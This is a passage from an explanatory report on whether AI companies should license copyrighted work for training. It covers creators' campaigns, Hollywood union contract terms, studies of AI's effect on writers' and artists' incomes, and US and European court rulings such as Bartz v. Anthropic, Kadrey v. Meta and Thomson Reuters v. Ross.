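| **Imitation of a living artist** | Control over copies of a voice, face or style | Only if the artist agrees to the deal |
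| **Replacement** | Limits on replacing people, or another source of income | Only if it makes up for the lost work |

American law already separates payment from consent in music. Once a song is out, anyone can record a cover version by paying a set fee, and the songwriter can't refuse. Under a similar rule for AI training, novelists would be paid but would have no say in whether their books were used. Most creators' organisations want a voluntary licence instead, which would give creators both payment and the right to refuse.

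Credit matters a lot to some people who don't ask for money. Many photographers let anyone use their pictures for free as long as the photographer is named. Giving credit is hard with AI because a model's answer usually depends very slightly on each of millions of works. It is easier when a chatbot looks up a particular article and summarises it. The University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* describes a voluntary 12-month commitment among archives and special collections to favour AI systems whose outputs people can trace.

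Copyright protects the words of a novel but not its style, so a training licence may not stop AI from imitating an author. Voices have more protection. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled that Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The proposed NO FAKES Act, which Hypebot reports that the Human Artistry Campaign supports, would create a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. Some artists would happily sell that right. In 2023, the musician Grimes invited people to make songs with an AI copy of her voice in return for half the royalties. A right over written style would be much harder to justify, since crime writers have imitated Raymond Chandler for eighty years and readers mostly enjoy the results.

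Creators' complaint that AI replaces them is the hardest to settle with a licence. Adobe says it trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed and public domain pictures, but illustrators can still lose clients to it. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith refused, saying he might accept enough money never to have to work again, since that was where the technology was heading.

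### A statement, a silent album and a slogan

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, because he disagreed with its free use of copyrighted work, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. He then organised the Statement on AI Training, which more than 30,000 people had signed by 25 October 2024, within days of its launch (Authors Guild (2024)). Licensing would end the unlicensed use the Statement's signatories oppose, but it would protect livelihoods only if the fees were large or the models replaced few people.

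Newton-Rex has cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 66% of respondents opposed training on publicly available data without permission and 74% wanted rights holders to be paid (Publishers Weekly). The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album that Newton-Rex also organised. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, and its 12 track titles spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Ministers had proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. That would have reversed the usual rule on consent, because a songwriter who never heard about the scheme would have counted as agreeing to it. Script.ie (2026) reports that American campaigners later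 credited the musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, with helping to defeat the plan.

The Human Artistry Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on 22 January 2026 with newspaper advertisements and social media posts. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) counted more than 700 signatories, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and R.E.M., and the total later passed 1,000. The declaration calls unlicensed training "theft, plain and simple", but also praises AI companies that have made licensing deals and says "it is possible to have it all", meaning both fast-developing AI and respect for creators' rights (Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026)).

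The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, asked its members to join the campaign because AI takes their work without permission "and competes with the creators themselves". The campaign's proposed remedy is a licence, which would address the lack of permission but may do nothing about the competition.

### What the Hollywood unions won

Film and television unions have concentrated on AI replacing or imitating their members. They have won much less on training, partly because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. If a studio licenses a thousand scripts to an AI company, the resulting model is fully licensed, but the writers may get nothing.

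The Writers Guild of America won its first AI terms after a strike in 2023. Studios must tell writers when material given to them contains AI-generated text, and can't force them to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and lets the union ask for a discussion that can include payment (WGA), but it gives writers no veto and doesn't guarantee them any money.

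The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got the same right to notice and discussion in its four-year contract, which began in July 2026. Its other terms are stronger. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- From July 2027, producers of new films and programmes need an actor's consent before using a digital copy of the actor to dub a performance into another language.
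- Producers who use a copy that they did not create themselves must pay at least the daily rate for a performer.
- During a strike, producers can't use a digital copy where they would need consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- Producers say they won't put a "synthetic", an invented AI character that looks human, in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value".

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. Negotiators had expected the union to ask for something simpler, a "Tilly Tax" named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid a human actor's wage into a fund, removing much of the incentive to replace people. Studio sources told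 TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter.

SAG-AFTRA said its 2025 commercials contracts were the union's first to restrict the use of performers' work to train generative AI.

### Does a model learn as a student does?

The moral case for requiring a licence has four premises:

1. AI companies train their models on work that other people made.
2. That work is a large part of what makes the models valuable.
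3. The companies sell the results, often to the same customers.
4. Nobody should profit from other people's work, in competition with them, without their agreement.

If all four are true, companies should get a licence before training on creators' work. Defenders of AI companies usually dispute the fourth. A young crime writer can read 300 crime novels, work out how their authors hide clues, and sell a novel to the same readers. She has profited from those authors' work and competes with them without having asked permission, but nobody thinks she owes them money. Defenders argue that if a model also learns general patterns from its training text, its makers shouldn't have to pay either.

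*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) argues that "humans read; AI systems copy". Training requires an exact copy of the book, while human memory doesn't store books word for word. This difference matters a great deal in copyright law but seems less important morally. If engineers built a model that learned by viewing each page once through a camera and saving no copy, most novelists would probably object just as strongly.

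Students also usually buy the book or borrow it from a library that did, while AI companies often haven't done either. Anthropic got at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another, but it also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. A student only buys one copy of a novel, which might earn the author two dollars. The student comparison is therefore an argument against piracy, but it gives creators very little if a company buys their books.

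Scale is a better reason to treat the two differently. Someone who read a book a day would finish about 22,000 in sixty years, and would need about 19,000 years to read seven million. The crime writer then competes as one author, publishing perhaps a book a year, while a model can write for millions of customers at once. People accepted free learning when each learner could do only so much with it. A village that lets anyone fish in its lake with a rod could still object to a trawler, even though both are fishing.

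The student is also a person, and charging her for what she learns from a library book would restrict what she can think about and become. A company that has to pay faces higher costs, which it may pass on to its customers.

Competition by itself is not a wrong. As Chakrabarty and his co-authors point out, if a thousand people write romances after reading Barbara Cartland, they compete with her without infringing her copyright. Photographers took a great deal of work from portrait painters and owed them nothing, but nobody had to copy the painters' portraits to build a camera.

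Creators can therefore replace the fourth premise with the narrower claim that companies should not use people's work without their agreement to build something that can replace those people on a large scale. This claim does not rule out what the crime writer and the camera maker do. It supports a right to payment more strongly than a right to refuse, because cheap books and pictures also benefit the public, and society already lets musicians record cover versions without the songwriter's permission if they pay a fee. The argument also depends on whether AI actually replaces the people whose work went into it.

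### A blind test of human and AI writing

The three researchers tested this. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and sample passages.

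The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

Without fine-tuning, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The general readers already thought the AI passages were better written. Fine-tuning brought the experts round too. They chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style. For general readers the figures were 70% and 80%. (The paper also gives the experts' result on style as an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds like eight to one, but 74% is closer to three to one.)

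Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning that text into a novel. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

A reader who prefers a model's 450-word passage might not enjoy 300 pages of its writing, or might not want to buy them after learning that AI wrote them. The human writers were also imitating someone else, and most novelists don't do their best work that way. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best ones.

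A more important limitation for the licensing dispute is that all the models had probably learned from copyrighted books before the experiment began, so it can't show how well a model would write if it had never been trained on one. But it shows that further training on one author's books makes a model much better at imitating that author, so the case for requiring a licence is strongest for that kind of fine-tuning.

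In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise, a loss of confidence that licence fees would do little to address.

### Sales and incomes

Evidence from real markets shows losses for some creators, though the size of those losses is uncertain. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. The detector flagged more than 25% of the text in a fifth of the novels. Those books earned 11% of the revenue, which is less than their share of titles but still substantial.

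The number of books in the sample that sold copies in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. But the sample contains only books published since 2023, so it starts almost empty and fills up with older titles whose sales have faded. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, using what each book earned up to 90 days after release. By that measure, average revenue for books with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases.

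It rose by 35% in the eighth (fantasy, supernatural and horror), where AI books appeared last and were least common. That fits with AI books crowding out human ones, but fantasy may simply have become more popular, and the researchers say their comparisons show only associations.

A stock-image website offers a cleaner test because it allowed AI images in some markets and banned them in others. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the two groups of markets before and after the change in December 2022. The latest estimates, in Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), are that total sales rose by 82%, while sales of non-AI images fell by 28% and the number of artists selling them fell by 29%. The exact figures are not very settled, since *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that a year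 earlier the researchers had put the rise in total sales at only 39%.

Buyers clearly gained, because they had more images to choose from and average quality rose. The loss to artists is harder to judge, because some of those who stopped selling ordinary images may have started selling AI ones, and the study doesn't follow what they earned elsewhere. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found a related pattern on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. After a popular image generator launched, illustrators who didn't mainly use AI posted less. Comic artists were less affected, probably because a comic needs its characters to look consistent across panels. This paper measures posts and attention but not income.

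Freelancers seem to have lost work early on. Writers in exposed fields got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release, according to a study that *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises another study, which found that job postings for automatable writing and coding fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and postings for image creation by 17%. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest. These studies cover particular websites, and clients who stopped posting jobs there may have hired somebody elsewhere.

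Surveys give larger numbers. In one by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to AI by early 2024, and 37% reported lower income (CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*). Illustrators who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them.

In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, published by the Association for Cultural Economics International, the economist Christos Makridis found less damage across artistic occupations as a whole. He compared the occupations that language models could help with most against those they could help with least. Earnings in the more exposed occupations showed no clear collapse, though the effect on employment was uncertain. His results and the freelance studies can both be right, because salaries change slowly and average earnings can hold steady while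 the people who earned least leave the profession.

None of this research compares unlicensed models with licensed ones. If the stock-image site had accepted only pictures from licensed generators like Firefly, human artists might have lost just as many sales, but they would at least have had a claim to some of the new revenue.

### Creators who disagree with each other

Individual creators and creative companies largely agree that AI companies should pay, but they agree much less about who should get the money. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) claims that the two groups "have never been more united". However, Complete Music Update reports that musicians' groups have increasingly criticised the major record labels for secrecy over their deals with Suno and Udio, which make AI music generators.

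Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and Public Knowledge, argue that independent artists would gain little from licensing because only large rights holders can negotiate deals. IPWatchdog's article replies that those artists would be even worse off if nobody needed a licence. This is true, but the payments could be small. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year for ten million books, each book would bring in $100 a year, which would be welcome but not enough for a novelist to live on.

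Some artists reject AI whatever the price. In 2023, the songwriter Nick Cave called lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". A voluntary licence would let him keep his songs out of the training data, but it wouldn't protect him from competition, because omitting one songwriter's work barely affects a model. Creators who bargain alone have little leverage for the same reason, which is a good argument for negotiating through unions or collecting societies.

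Some creators use AI themselves. One romance author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. Many creators use it with less enthusiasm. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that most used generative AI. Most of those users expected it to shrink their market, but they tended to think it would replace other people. The study suggests that they may eventually be affected too, because clients who know how fast the tools are will start paying for less time.

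A few writers' organisations defend fair use. The best known is the Authors Alliance. Many of its members are academics who care more about finding readers than about royalties. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that had used a competitor's material to train its AI. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a "disservice to fair use".

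Scholars have practical reasons to worry about a strict licensing rule. A historian who wants to use software to analyze 10,000 twentieth-century novels can't negotiate with every publisher, while Google can afford to. Lawmakers could exempt non-commercial research, but they would then need to stop companies from paying a university to train models for them.

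## Whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful

As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether a company needs a licence to train AI on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Two judges in California have ruled, for different reasons, that training a chatbot on books was lawful in the cases before them. An appeals court in Philadelphia has ruled that training a legal search engine on a competitor's material was unlawful.

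### A novel and the four factors

A company that copies a detective novel, along with millions of other texts, to train a chatbot needs a legal defence, because copying a whole book without permission is normally infringement. In the United States, that defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and no single one is decisive, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Judges first consider the purpose of the copying. They are more willing to allow copying that is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A company that trains a chatbot on a novel has a good argument that its copying is transformative, because the novel entertains readers while the chatbot translates letters and fixes computer code. But the chatbot can also write detective stories, which may serve the same purpose as the novel. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against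 the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and the photographer could have licensed her picture for the same purpose. Copyright owners now cite that ruling against AI companies.

The nature of the work also counts against the company, because copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, but this factor rarely decides a case.

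The third factor is how much the company copied. It took the whole book, which would usually hurt its defence, but a transformative purpose can justify copying everything. Google scanned millions of complete books to build a search tool, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed it, partly because users saw only short snippets.

Finally, judges consider the effect on the market for the novel. Its author could claim that the chatbot reproduces so much of her book that people don't need to buy it, or that she has lost a licence fee. She could also claim that the chatbot helps people publish thousands of other detective novels, so that hers sells fewer copies. Lawyers call this last harm market dilution. Most judges would count the first harm, but they disagree about the other two.

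### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over books that it had copied while developing its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on three things the company had done:

- Training Claude on the books was fair use.
- Buying printed books, scanning them and throwing away the paper was fair use.
- Downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not.

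Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the writers' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to more competing books. The writers had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and he said a case about that would be different.

The claim over the pirated library was due to go to trial. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers only about 482,000 books because many of the seven million files were duplicates or lacked a timely copyright registration. That is roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

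The sum is about four times the legal minimum of $362 million for that many books, and about 2% of the $72 billion maximum. It is best understood as a penalty for piracy, because Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book at $20 for less than $10 million in total and, under Alsup's ruling, trained on all of them. The settlement doesn't license any future training, and other courts don't have to follow it.

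### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same court. Thirteen writers, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these writers had lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

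The writers argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but nobody had got it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that they had lost licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count. He thought market dilution was a much better argument, but they had barely made it. He expected the typical romance or spy novel to be especially vulnerable to dilution. He found Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing, because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

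These remarks are not binding, because Chhabria didn't need them to reach his decision. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) stresses this in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* and agrees with the Justice Department that the judge wrote them without proper arguments from either side.

A writer who sued today would have better evidence of market dilution, such as Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues' study of self-published novels, though it shows only associations. She would probably also have to show that training on unlicensed books caused the dilution, which would be hard if a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have diluted the market just as much.

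The two judges also treated piracy differently. Meta had downloaded pirated books too, but Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it was for, and so allowed it. Two companies therefore did much the same thing, and one of them paid $1.5 billion while the other won. (Meta still had to face a separate claim that it had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.)

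### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

An American appeals court first ruled on AI training on 29 September 2026, in a case about a very different kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors summarize the legal points in each decision in short headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from the decisions themselves, which nobody owns.

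Ross needed examples of good and bad answers to train its system, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the contractor graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The trial judge found that 2,243 of the questions were so close to a headnote that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

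Judge Stephanos Bibas had planned to leave fair use to a jury, but in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he changed his mind and decided the question himself, ruling against Ross. He remarked that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". The appeals court agreed with the result. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

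Ross argued that its purpose was new because users never saw a headnote. The court called the copying "minimally transformative, at best", since Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that Google's book search could send readers to the books, while Ross hoped to replace Westlaw and advertised against it. Ross also cited cases in which companies had copied software because they could not make compatible products any other way. But Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court decisions, and the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

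At the hearing in June, the judges repeatedly asked who would win if each side took two of the four fair use factors, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The factors had split that way in the trial court, and Ross's lawyer said Ross should still win. The appeals court didn't need to decide this because it gave Ross only the second factor, which favored Ross because headnotes are largely factual. Ross had used 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had taken more than it needed. The court gave Thomson Reuters the market factor because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had already switched.

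Ross's system was not generative and could only return existing passages. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that the system copied relatively uncreative material and competed more directly with the copyright owner than the chatbots in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases do. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California and New York, which have most of the big AI cases.

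In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) nevertheless argues on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, that the court's reasoning should worry companies that make generative AI. The ruling does help copyright owners in one way. If judges consider what the finished product is for, and not just the technical step of training, a company can't win just by saying that its model analyses text instead of displaying it.

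The Authors Alliance, which supported Ross, objects partly to another aspect of the decision, its handling of the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, when there are very few ways to express an idea, copyright doesn't protect the words, because protecting them would give somebody ownership of the idea. A headnote has to state a point of law accurately, usually in no more than 800 characters, and editors generally follow the court's own language. On this view, headnotes can be worded in so few ways that Thomson Reuters should have had little or nothing to sue over.

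The Copyright Alliance is probably right that the court's method will spread, but it would help some copyright owners more than others. A newspaper can argue that people ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading the paper, which sounds like Westlaw's complaint. That argument is harder for a novelist to make, because most people who use a chatbot aren't looking for a novel.

### Lost fees and crowded markets

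When a company copies a book without paying, counting the author's lost licence fee as market harm is circular. The company owed a fee only if the law required a licence, which is what the judge must decide. If every fee an owner would have liked to charge counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a draft report that accepted both lost fees and dilution as possible harms. The judges and the Justice Department have taken different views:

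| | Do lost licence fees count? | Does market dilution count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Alsup (Bartz)** | No | No |
| **Chhabria (Kadrey)** | No | Yes, with evidence |
| **Bibas (Ross, trial court)** | Yes, including fees from a future market | Not at issue |
| **Copyright Office (2025)** | Yes, where a licensing market exists or is likely | Yes |
| **Justice Department (2026)** | Opposes requiring licences | No |

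Older cases suggest a way to avoid this circular reasoning. In 1994, the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost licensing fees as harm because a clearing house already sold permission to make such copies. Twenty years later, the same court said that lost fees count only when the copying substitutes for the original. A New York judge who finds that training is highly transformative may therefore have to ignore the licensing market, however large it grows.

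The Copyright Alliance told the court hearing the OpenAI cases in New York that robust markets for training licences already exist. It cited deals such as those between the New York Times and Amazon, and between the major record labels and the AI music company Klay. Sag (2026) replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that companies sign many such deals to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, so the deals don't prove that a broader market exists. He also thinks licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet, where a model learns from billions of works.

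Sag's point about scale is convincing for web pages and forum posts, whose authors may be impossible to find, but less so for books. The Anthropic settlement required lawyers to identify about 482,000 books and work out whom to pay for them. This was slow and expensive, and happened only under the threat of enormous damages, but it suggests that paying for books in bulk is possible.

The argument over dilution is about what copyright is for. The Justice Department calls the theory "deeply flawed" because a new novel that copies nobody's words is lawful competition, even if it takes readers from older ones. Sag agrees that copyright protects an author's expression and not her market share. But the statute requires judges to consider how the copying affects the value of the original, and it doesn't limit how that effect comes about. In earlier fair use cases, one act of copying rarely helped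 produce thousands of rival works, so judges have little precedent for either view.

### Whether a model contains the books

Even if training is lawful, the finished model might be an illegal copy of works it was trained on. Under American law, a copy is a physical object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, with or without a machine. A music file qualifies, although nobody can hear the song by reading the numbers in it. A model's weights are also numbers, so whether they count as a copy of a book depends largely on whether the model can reproduce the book's text.

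In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether models whose weights anyone can download had memorised passages from books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above 50%. This is a demanding test, because the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%.

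By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. Very popular books probably appear many times in the training data, as complete copies and in quotations on websites. This helps explain why Kadrey and the other writers could get so little of their work out of Llama. It could also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, since a model may contain one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

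AI companies can say that ordinary users don't paste in half a page of Harry Potter to get the other half. That is a good answer to the claim that the model replaces the book, but it doesn't really answer the claim that the model contains the book, since a model could contain text that users rarely extract. If the weights are a copy, anyone who puts an open model online is distributing copies, and a judge could order a company to destroy its model. Keeping the weights private would reduce the first risk but not the second.

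Two European courts gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the model to British users. The judge rejected that argument because the model did not store the pictures it was trained on, but she gave Getty permission to appeal.

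In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model contained the lyrics and that storing them there was unlawful copying. This ruling was also open to appeal.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show the judges its lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, while Getty's case did not rest on proof that Stable Diffusion contained particular photographs. Both decisions are consistent with a rule that a model contains only the works it can reproduce. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 70B would contain much of Harry Potter and almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

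### Rules in other countries

Since 2019, European Union law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. For work published online, the opt-out must be in a form that software can read. Owners can't opt out of copying by research institutions. The Munich court accepted that this exception can cover preparing training data, but held that it didn't cover the memorised lyrics.

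An opt-out gives authors only limited protection, because an author can put a notice on her own website but not on every site that quotes or pirates her book. It also comes too late for models that companies have already trained, as the ArtStation artists found.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, extends this to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it did the training. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this with the American government's position. A company could win a copyright case in New York and still have to respect a French novelist's opt-out to sell its model in Paris. It is unclear how far a European regulator could enforce that against training in Texas, partly because recitals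 help judges interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

British law currently allows copying for computer analysis without permission only when the purpose is non-commercial research. After musicians and other creators campaigned against the government's opt-out plan, ministers said in March 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option. Getty's case shows that a company can avoid the existing rule by training its model abroad.

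Australia's government ruled out a general exception for AI training in October 2025 and began looking at paid licensing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia. Japan is much more permissive. Since 2019 it has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

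### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next important American decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and the New York Times sued OpenAI separately in 2023, and the Times also sued OpenAI's partner, Microsoft. In April 2025, a dozen such cases were combined in Stein's court. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Stein had not ruled by early December.

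Damages could reach billions of dollars. News publishers say OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work qualified for a separate award, the legal minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. Many may not qualify, because courts sometimes treat a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

On 1 September, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's central argument. It told Stein that training a language model on written works is "exceedingly transformative", because the model learns statistical patterns in the text and isn't meant to pass the text on to readers. It wants judges to consider a chatbot's answers separately. If ChatGPT printed a Times article word for word, the newspaper could still sue over that answer, but the answer wouldn't make the training unlawful.

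The department also warned that requiring a licence for training could limit competition between AI companies, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford one. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes this argument at length, including the claim that the fees would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Accelerationists similarly complain that safety rules favour the largest companies. The department's argument would have some force if publishers demanded large payments in advance, but much less if fees rose with a company's revenue, because a start-up with no customers would then pay almost nothing.

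The Justice Department's filing goes further than the White House's policy framework, which left the question to the courts. It surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. Stein is free to ignore it. Ross drew the appeals court's attention to the filing but still lost. Thomson Reuters had replied that the filing didn't support Ross's defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). That seems right, because the department was writing about language models.

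Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the publishers and authors. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, support OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. This distinction seems sensible because someone who reads a chatbot's copy of an article has little reason to visit the original site, and that harm is much easier to prove than market dilution. The distinction would help newspapers more than novelists, whose books are rarely on open web pages that a chatbot could fetch.

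Stein could also decide that the facts are too disputed and send the question to a jury. Whoever loses will almost certainly appeal, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between the different approaches, so a final answer could take years. Meanwhile, Harfield counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November alone. Some plaintiffs are also trying claims that depend less on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October accuse it of getting around technical protections, and American courts have often been reluctant to accept fair use as a defence to that.

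## Where the creators' demands meet the dispute over pace

If the courts decide that companies need a licence to train AI, accelerationists expect the damage to go far beyond a few large bills from publishers. Marc Andreessen's investment firm explained why in a filing to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, Andreessen Horowitz's *Comments of a16z* (2023). The argument goes like this:

1. A good language model has to learn from an enormous variety of text, approaching everything ever written.
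2. Much of that text is under copyright, and nobody could find all the owners and bargain with them.
3. Paying each owner more than a trivial amount would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.
4. Only the largest technology companies could afford that, so start-ups would have to give up.
5. China would carry on without paying, and the United States would probably lose its lead.

The firm concluded that the cost of "actual or potential copyright liability" would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models.

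Others have focused on competition with China. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House for OpenAI, warned that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That July, President Trump said that paying for every book and article was "not doable" and that "China's not doing it", according to IPI's transcript, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*.

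Ross Intelligence, the legal search company that Thomson Reuters sued, made a version of the argument in March 2026, when it told the appeals court that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. It cited Anthropic's filings in a dispute with the Defense Department as evidence of how heavily the government relies on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross had shut down in 2021, so it was concerned about the precedent rather than its own search engine, but the court ruled against it.

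### What licences would cost

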